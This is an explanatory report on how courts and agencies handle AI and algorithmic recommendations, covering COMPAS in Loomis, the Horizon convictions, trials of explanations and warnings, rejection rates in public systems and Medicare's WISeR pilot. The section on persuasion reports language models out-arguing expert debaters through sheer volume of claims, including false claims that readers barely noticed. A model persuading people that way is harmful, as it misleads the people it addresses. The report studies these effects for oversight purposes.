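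National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* favours training judges over changing the rules on suspected fakes. Training would also help with reliability, since a new rule is of little use to a judge who doesn't think to ask about the validation data. But neither training nor the decisions in *Weber*, *Puloka* and *Kohls* settle which test a judge should apply when a clerk brings her a printout, because the judges in those cases were examining the work of people presented as experts or the technicians behind it.

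The gap seems real, and a narrow rule requiring an expert for a machine's conclusions would close it. The argument for waiting is that nobody has yet written a definition that covers those conclusions without also covering ordinary software.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Even a perfect Rule 707 would not cover many of the decisions in which officials use risk scores. Apart from the rules on privilege, the federal evidence rules do not apply when judges issue warrants, set bail or sentence offenders. Hearing officers in unemployment appeals generally don't follow formal evidence rules either. If the woman appealed the $2,800 debt, the hearing officer would probably admit the flag, so her better argument would be that a quarterly total alone cannot establish an overpayment.

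In *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His court file included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and they rated him high risk. He argued that relying on them at sentencing violated due process, partly because the supplier kept its method secret.

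In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of a man whose judge had seen his risk scores, which were generated by software. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor could a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. The judge had to give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the scores had to carry five written warnings.

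| Warning | What a judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The supplier has withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the score | Ask for other evidence, but not correct the score |
| The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals | Look for facts about this defendant |
| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Be cautious, without knowing how much to discount |
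| Nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and the tool needs constant monitoring | Set the score aside until somebody has |
| The supplier built the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole | Use it only for conditions of supervision |

The last two warnings concern people and tasks outside the validated domain, so they could have been grounds for refusing the scores. The court instead passed the warnings on to each sentencing judge. A judge cannot use a warning that appears in every report to tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one, and none of the five warnings includes an error rate. Experiments can test whether such warnings change decisions.

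The limits on use are stronger, but they are hard to enforce. A high score can influence a judge, who can then list the defendant's record and conduct as independent reasons for the sentence. An appeal court reading those reasons could not tell whether the sentence would have been shorter without the score.

The court could have learned more about COMPAS before ruling, but it refused to let the supplier file a brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her colleagues had trouble understanding how COMPAS worked.

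### The presumption behind the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This presumption applies even when nobody knows how reliable the system is, whereas a strict intake standard would require evidence of reliability first.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed. Proof was becoming difficult as systems grew more complicated, and the commission thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

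At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Some of its faults were not obvious, did not come from wrong entries, and could make money appear to be missing from a branch. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly in cases the Post Office brought itself.

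A defendant needed only some evidence of a fault to make the prosecution prove that Horizon was working, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon's data. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, finding that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

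The presumption made the convictions easier to obtain, but the Post Office's silence was at least as important. Bringing back section 69 might have achieved little, since Fujitsu employees were willing to testify that the system worked.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It suggested excluding routine digital material, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings, from any change, because otherwise every defendant in a drink-driving case could demand proof that the device worked. The ministry thus faced the same problem of definition as the American committee. It had not changed the law by the end of 2025.

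Paul Marshall, an English barrister, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed a less demanding first step. A party relying on a computer system would disclose its known errors, audits and security records. The party would not have to prove that the system was reliable unless those records gave reason to doubt it. Under this proposal, Misra's lawyers would have been entitled to the list of known Horizon errors before her trial.

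## Does more information help people reject wrong recommendations?

Seema Misra's lawyers wanted a list of Horizon's errors because they already suspected one, but the officer who opens the $2,800 flag may suspect nothing and want to close the file. Showing her an error rate, an explanation or a warning helps the claimant only if it leads her to reject a wrong flag. Researchers have tested whether such information does this, mostly on doctors and paid online participants.

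### What users ask for

*Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted a reason for each prediction, but they also asked about the program's known strengths and limits, what its designers had optimised it for, and its "subjective point-of-view", much as they would want to know a colleague's standards before asking for a second opinion.

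The sixteen people Yu and colleagues interviewed in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector also worried about what would happen to them if the software was wrong. Doctors asked who would be liable. A lawyer said that some vendors promise to cover a firm's losses from chatbot errors, but that the lawyer alone remains responsible to the client. A public-sector interviewee was comfortable asking for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong one fails as soon as somebody types it in, but few recommendations are that easy to check.

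People can ask for information that doesn't help them. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that giving pathologists introductory notes on a medical AI assistant affected how they used it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the pathologists caught more errors.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

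Suppose a new screen raises the share of correct decisions at the benefits office from 70% to 80%. The officers may have become better at spotting wrong flags, or they may simply be following the software more often, including when it is wrong. To tell these apart, researchers look at cases where the person and the program disagree, and calculate two rates:

- **Switching:** when the person was wrong at first and the program was right, how often did the person change her answer?
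- **Holding firm:** when the person was right at first and the program was wrong, how often did she keep her answer?

The rate of holding firm measures how often people detect wrong recommendations in cases they could solve alone. Information that only increases trust will raise the rate of switching and lower the rate of holding firm, and information that only increases suspicion will do the reverse. Useful information raises at least one of these rates without lowering the other.

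Some experiments cannot measure whether more information helps people reject wrong recommendations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so participants who followed it more often would have looked more accurate.

### Explanations

The best-known trial of explanations used an image model rather than a language model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Six cases came with a model's prediction, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of them. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231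 did not.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they used the normal model with its explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they used the biased model without explanations. Adding explanations to the biased model recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. The explanations did contain warning signs, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

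Explanations may also add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a program's prediction, and 88.5% when the program also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant, and these averages do not separate out the scans the program got wrong.

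A language model's explanation can be fluent even when its answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 American volunteers eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The volunteers saw a language model's answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three source links. The table shows how often their final answer was correct. Because each question had only two possible answers, the bottom row is also the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that volunteers rejected.

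| | Answer alone | With explanation | With source links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often in both rows, except when the flaw was visible. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and volunteers did better on those questions. In one, the model answered yes to a question about Brazil, then gave the country 213 million of the continent's 430 million people. Michael McDonald had similarly caught ChatGPT's bad reasons at the NEH.

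Visible reasoning can also reduce distrust of correct answers. Doctors in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) distrusted 4.6% of correct outputs from an agentic system, which works through a case in steps, compared with 52.9% from a non-agentic reasoning model. They trusted both systems' wrong outputs at similar rates, 23.9% and 27.4%. However, the doctors ranked outputs instead of deciding cases, and the two systems may have differed in more than their visible reasoning.

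### Trained doctors and planted errors

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

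Training might help where experience is not enough. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unmodified. The other group received them with errors inserted into three of the six, which the researchers intended to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

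*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, among 44 doctors, those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

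These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole 14-point difference came from the other three, the loss there was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

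### Stated accuracy and a traffic light

The same team then tested whether extra information could reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

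The result is promising, but the overall score does not show whether the gain came from rejecting bad advice or accepting more of the good advice. The trial also did not test the two cues separately. The traffic light probably contributed more to the gain, because doctors could use it to identify which three recommendations to doubt, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. The errors may have been easy to detect because the researchers had planted them, and the rating models had no particular reason to share them. When an error arises naturally, models that learned from similar text may all make it and rate the recommendation green. At the benefits office, three models that never received the woman's start date could all approve the flag.

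### Warnings and highlighted words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three simpler cues on about 400 online volunteers. The volunteers answered law-school admission questions and estimated quantities, such as a number of chickpeas. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was poor. A control group saw it plain, and each of the other groups saw one of these versions:

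- the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it
- the same advice with words highlighted where the model had given them a low probability
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it

On the law questions, the reminder helped people both switch to correct advice and hold firm against wrong advice, and it was the only cue that significantly improved the balance between the two. The highlighting and the unstated answer led people to resist more wrong advice, but also seemed to make them ignore more correct advice. On the estimates, no cue reliably helped people tell good advice from bad. Final accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's on either task.

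Highlighting low-probability words has another weakness. A low probability means only that the model had other plausible words. A model that assumes even wages can write "overpaid" with near certainty, so highlighting can miss the error if that assumption is wrong.

The reminder's success is surprising because it was identical on every answer, but each volunteer saw only two questions of each kind. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* cautions that people learn to ignore a repeated warning. A Wisconsin judge is more likely to do so than these volunteers, because every report with a COMPAS score contains the same five warnings.

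### Source links

In the experiment with the Brazil question, links were the only addition that improved both rows of the table, raising the detection rate by 10 points and correct answers by about 6 points when the model was right. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so volunteers who opened one could find that it contradicted a wrong answer. Forty-five wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when a source conflicted with it. Volunteers opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and when a fluent explanation came with the links, the detection rate fell back to 23.1%.

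Links are less helpful when the source appears to support the wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries sixteen multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The model was wrong on about one in eight of the questions that three doctors rated.

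The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's correct answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on how the citations looked to the doctors.

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
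| Held firm against a wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so these differences do not prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. A doctor who was already wavering may have read a citation more generously. Still, the right-hand column is a reason to train reviewers to judge whether a source supports the claim, which is the hardest step of a citation check.

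### Which information helped?

The table brings these results together, with an example of what each kind of information might look like beside the $2,800 flag.

| Information | At the benefits office | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Her wages averaged $400 a week" | No clear gain, or fewer rejections | Often more acceptance |
| Source links | The employer's return and her payslips | More rejections in one trial; far fewer in another when a source seemed to agree | More acceptance |
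| Stated accuracy and a case rating | "90% accurate overall; this case: red" | Probably more rejections | Not reported separately |
| Highlighted words | "eight weeks" in red | More rejections on one task of two | Probably less acceptance |
| Fixed warning | "Verify before use" | More rejections on one task of two | Slightly more acceptance on that task |
| Note on the validated domain | "Not tested on people who start a job mid-quarter" | Untested | Untested |

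Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the note in the last row, although the pathologists asked for this kind of information. ONC dropped its model cards partly because clinicians rarely opened them, but that doesn't show whether one relevant line on the screen would help. An office could show the note only on files outside the tested range, so that officers don't learn to ignore it. It could test the note on 200 old flags with known answers by showing it to a random half of the officers and counting how many wrong flags and how many correct flags each group rejects.

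### Deciding before seeing the advice

An institution can also require the officer to study the file and record her own finding before the program reveals its flag. She then keeps or changes her finding and gives a reason. This prevents the flag from shaping her first reading and leaves a record of how much it changed her finding.

The dermatology doctors answered before seeing the model's advice, but they still abandoned their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong, and ignored correct advice in 61 of the 171 where it could have helped them. The volunteers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also answered first. Their accuracy on the law questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

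Neither experiment tested whether answering first helps, because no participants saw the advice at the start. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Doctors who used AI performed better than those with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion, but this result doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more wrong advice.

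People are also poor at judging whether changing their minds improved their answers. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. An office that keeps officers' answers from before and after they see a recommendation can check the changes later without relying on the officers' impressions.

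The main drawback of having officers record their own findings before they see the program's flags is the time it takes. Suppose an officer handles 60 flags a week and needs 20 minutes to reach her own finding on each. Recording a finding every time would take 20 hours a week. Doing it for a random tenth of the files would take two hours and still measure how much the flags influence her. Recording her finding first makes no difference, however, if she has no better evidence than the program. Given only the quarterly return, she may divide $5,200 by thirteen, just as the program did.

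### When the model argues its case

A draft finding from a language model may run to several pages of argument, and recent models argue persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, first posted in June. In the study, volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who were paid to prepare for about eight hours on average. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

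The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words a message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Volunteers could barely tell when they were given false claims. The share of such claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

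This suggests that how honest a long draft seems to an officer is a poor guide to its accuracy. An office could limit drafts to a few claims, each with a page reference to the file. The officer would then have less to check, although the experiments did not test whether shorter arguments help people catch errors.

The results do not imply that a model can persuade any reviewer of anything. The volunteers discussed policies on which people reasonably differ, and they had no case file or duty to check one, whereas a reviewer can settle the $2,800 question by looking at a payslip. The models' effect also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among volunteers whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. But a benefits decision takes less than five months, so the fading would not protect the claimant.

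Hackenburg and colleagues had also told the models to persuade. In one experiment, they instructed a model to raise money for Save the Children, and it increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) told its model only that a user would ask for advice on sharing a possible £97 lottery prize with a charity. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. The experiments differ in other ways, so the instruction to persuade may not explain the different results. The possibility that it does is still a reason to keep a model's instructions in the provenance record, especially if a vendor paid on commission wrote them.

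### How far the results carry

None of these experiments tested benefits officers or judges working through a backlog. The Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, and the volunteers given the Brazil question finished in about 15 minutes. Nobody lost money or missed treatment because of a wrong answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks. A doctor in a real clinic can examine the patient again, which should help her catch errors, but she may also be tired and have a full waiting room. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

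The error rates are often unrealistic too. Researchers make half the advice wrong because they would otherwise need far more participants. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists may have been careful, or they may have been likely to misread many of the other cases the model got wrong even without it.

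The error rate also determines whether a cue is worth having. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose a cue raises the detection rate by *D* but makes people turn away an extra share *F* of the correct recommendations. If both errors are equally bad, the cue pays when

*w* × *D* > (1 − *w*) × *F*

In the Brazil experiment, removing the explanations would have raised the detection rate for wrong answers by 4.6 points, from 17.2% to 21.8%, and lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers by 11 points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, removal is worthwhile only when more than 70% of the answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 45 times as bad as refusing a correct one. Source links improved both rates in the same experiment, so they would have been worthwhile there at any error rate, although volunteers spent about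 half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

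## How often do reviewers reject recommendations in practice?

An office can easily calculate its *rejection rate*, the share of recommendations its officers reject, but that figure means little without an estimate of how many recommendations were wrong. Researchers can plant errors in an experiment and count the ones people catch, but a working office doesn't know which of its recommendations are wrong.

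### What a rejection rate can reveal

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong ones that officers reject) and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake. The rejection rate *R* is then

*R* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The last term can't be negative, so *e* × *d* is at most *R*, and

*d* ≤ *R* / *e*

Suppose officers at the benefits office reject 10 of 1,000 flags, and 200 of the 1,000 are wrong. Then *R* is 1%, *e* is 20%, and the officers caught at most 1/20, or 5%, of the errors. If only five flags were wrong, the formula gives 200%, so it sets no useful limit. The officers may have caught all five errors and also rejected five correct flags. We therefore can't tell from a 1% rejection rate alone whether the officers are careful or the program is good.

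A higher rejection rate isn't proof of careful review either. Each of the three offices below reviews 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong, and rejects 100.

| | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Office that draws lots | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Office that trusts the wrong signs | 0 | 100 | 0% |

To find out which of these it resembles, an office has to check some of the flags its officers accepted. Suppose 8 of the 10 rejected flags were wrong, and a random sample of 100 accepted flags contains 20 wrong ones. That suggests about 198 errors among the 990 accepted flags, so the officers caught 8 of roughly 206 errors, or about 4%. The office could also measure this by planting flags with known answers.

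### Low rates in four public systems

Older figures from European agencies show that staff rarely departed from a program's output, but none include a count of the errors staff missed.

| System | What the program proposes | How often staff changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, job centres | A profile that determines what help an unemployed person can get | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | A prisoner's risk of reoffending | 3.2% |
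| VioGén, Spanish police | A woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner | About 5% |
| IPIC, UK Home Office | Which immigration cases need action, and what action | No public figure found |

Poland introduced its system for profiling the unemployed in 2014. Staff entered a person's answers to a set of questions, and the program assigned one of three profiles. Staff changed the assigned profile in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry data publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, staff corrected at most 5.8% of those errors. Jędrzej Niklas, who worked on the foundation's 2015 report *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, listed lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief in the program's objectivity among the reasons staff so seldom intervened. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after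 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported the Catalan figure of 3.2% in 2021. Prison staff supply many of the answers from which RisCanvi calculates its risk level, so they can influence the result before they see it. A staff member who disagrees with the likely result might change an answer instead of rejecting the level afterwards, and the 3.2% would not include those cases.

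A wrong risk level is also hard to define. If a program rates 100 prisoners as having a 10% chance of reoffending and ten of them reoffend, the ratings were accurate, although an observer could count those ten "low-risk" prisoners as errors. For forecasts like these, *e* has to mean something other than a bad outcome, such as a score based on an incorrect record or on a factor that staff know doesn't apply.

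An external audit of Spain's VioGén program by the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that police kept the program's risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the detection rate for overestimates was zero, and the other 5% covers only cases in which an officer thought the program had underestimated the danger. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed. The program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Those deaths are a reason to look closely at low ratings, but they don't give an error rate, because the review left out the many women with low ratings who came to no further harm.

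Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents on IPIC under freedom of information law and published its findings in 2024. Officials reportedly have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office says that a human remains responsible for each decision, but the rule makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. If an officer doubts 10 of her 60 weekly recommendations and needs ten minutes to explain each rejection, rejecting all 10 would take her an extra hour and 40 minutes a week. An auditor could use the written reasons but would have nothing comparable for accepted recommendations.

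Rejection can also be routine. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that American clinicians overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 prescription warnings. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 warnings, clinicians therefore overrode about 28 rightly and 25 wrongly. These results are more informative than the European figures, but calculating a detection rate would also require judging the warnings that clinicians accepted.

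### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Some accounts of Medicare's WISeR pilot give the impression that people often overrule its software. Its published figures measure something else.

WISeR stands for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had seldom required doctors to get approval before a treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began requiring such approval in six states, for services it considers prone to waste or fraud. They include spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS hired one technology company for each state. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a request goes through these steps:

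1. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records. A doctor who skips this step faces a review before Medicare pays the claim.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible.
3. If the company is inclined to refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise has to review the request. CMS calls a refusal a "non-affirmation".
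4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.
5. If the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare denies the claim, the doctor or the patient can appeal.

CMS states that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes every recommendation against coverage. The requirement covers only refusals, so if the software wrongly approves a useless operation, no clinician at the company has to look at the request before surgery. CMS may find the mistake in a later audit.

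#### What the companies earn

CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from its reviews, so a company earns nothing from a treatment it approves. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the share at up to 20%, citing a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

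CMS points to several safeguards. It audits decisions, lowers payments to companies that make inaccurate ones, and can remove a company from the pilot. The company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and it loses its payment if a refusal leads to a successful appeal. But according to records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. If a treatment costs $1,000 and the company's share is 20%, the company earns $200 for refusing it, or $180 after the largest reduction. It keeps that $180 if the refusal was wrong but nobody appeals.

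#### Which step changed the result in Texas?

The best-known figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health handles the requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which relays reporting by Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review. Crowell & Moring attribute the difference to people approving requests that the AI model had denied. Under CMS's rules, however, the software can't issue a denial for people to reverse.

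The extra 22 points could have come from either of two steps, and the published figures don't separate them.

| Of every 100 requests | If Cohere's clinicians added the approvals on first review | If doctors won them by resubmitting |
|---|---|---|
| 62 approved at first | The software approved them | The software or a clinician approved them |
| 22 approved later | A clinician read the same file and approved it | A clinician approved after getting more records or talking to the doctor |
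| 16 not approved | Clinicians refused them, or they were still open | Clinicians refused them, or they were still open |

There is some support for each reading. According to AASM, an association of sleep doctors, EFF attributes the rise to "human review" in its complaint, which fits the middle column. Cohere's statement that its online process approves most requests in real time, reported in West's Texas Medical Association article *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, also fits that column. But "on first submission" suggests a second submission, as in the right-hand column. West also explains that a clinician must review a request before the company refuses it, and that the doctor can then resubmit it.

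On the first reading, clinicians approved 22 of the 38 requests that the software had left to them, or 58%. That would show that they don't simply refuse whatever the software fails to approve. But it wouldn't mean that they rejected 58% of the software's recommendations, because the software may pass a request to a person only because it can't find a document. On the second reading, the new evidence may have changed the result, so the figures would be almost no help in judging whether clinicians question the software.

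In KFF Health News's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, the chief executive of Humata Health, Oklahoma's company, reports an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases in which clinical data support approval. If 80 of every 100 requests deserve approval, the software would approve about 70 of them at once, and the other ten or so patients would depend on a clinician to notice that their requests were sound.

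To calculate a rejection rate, CMS would have to record what the software showed the clinician and what the clinician then decided. A program can influence a refusal without recommending one, for instance by summarising the records or listing the criteria the patient seems not to meet. According to Think Global Health, Humata said CMS tracks data on refusals across the pilot, and Cohere referred questions about them to CMS.

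Two cases that doctors described to KFF Health News show why that record matters. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but a reviewer refused the request because of numbness. In Arizona, a patient needed an injection in the neck, but the refusal was about procedures in the mid-back. The doctors suspect AI errors. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any hallucinations. A tired person can also misread a file. If the mistakes began in a machine-written summary, the clinicians who signed the refusals missed errors they could have found by opening the records.

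#### Other states and other insurers

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that only 47% of Virtix Health's decisions in Washington state up to 30 March were approvals. EFF found that Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved there in the first three months, and that two of the six companies together refused more than 20,000.

These rates are hard to compare with those of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, where insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Those plans require approval for a much wider range of treatments, while CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste. Doctors in the pilot states were also new to the paperwork. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that individual insurers'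 denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025. The 16% of Texas requests without approval falls within that range, even if all of them were refused.

A company's approval rate can also change when its reviewers do nothing differently. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), CMS planned to exempt doctors from the process if they had made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved, starting in Washington in July. Suppose a company approves 840 of 1,000 requests, and 300 of those requests come from doctors whose requests it approves 95% of the time. Once those doctors leave the process, the company approves 555 of the remaining 700, and its rate drops from 84% to 79%, which a critic might mistake for stricter review.

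In Ohio, an approval might not have involved any review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. According to EFF's records, CMS would not postpone the start, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was probably the least harmful choice for patients, but any approvals from that period can't be used to judge the quality of Innovaccer's software or its clinicians.

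#### What CMS demanded from the companies

CMS sent early compliance demands to at least four of the six companies over delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors, according to EFF's account in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours.

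CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because it had missed the required response times (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*). Virtix acknowledged early difficulties but told reporters that any pilot has them (OPB, *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, 2026).

These demands show that CMS was watching the companies, but not whether it was finding wrong refusals. A late answer shows up in a computer log, whereas finding a wrong refusal requires someone to reread the patient's file. A company under pressure to answer within 72 hours might also give its clinicians less time to read.

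The pilot has reduced treatment. A research letter in JAMA, summarised by TechTarget, found that the volume of the affected services fell by about 20% compared with other states in the first half of 2026. The researchers could not tell how much of the missing care was wasteful. Some doctors may have stopped proposing the treatment, and approval rates do not include patients for whom no request was made.

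### Child-welfare staff who received wrong scores

WISeR's figures can't show how staff respond to wrong scores when nobody has told them anything is wrong, but a software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers observe this.

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 a program has given the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history in county records. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

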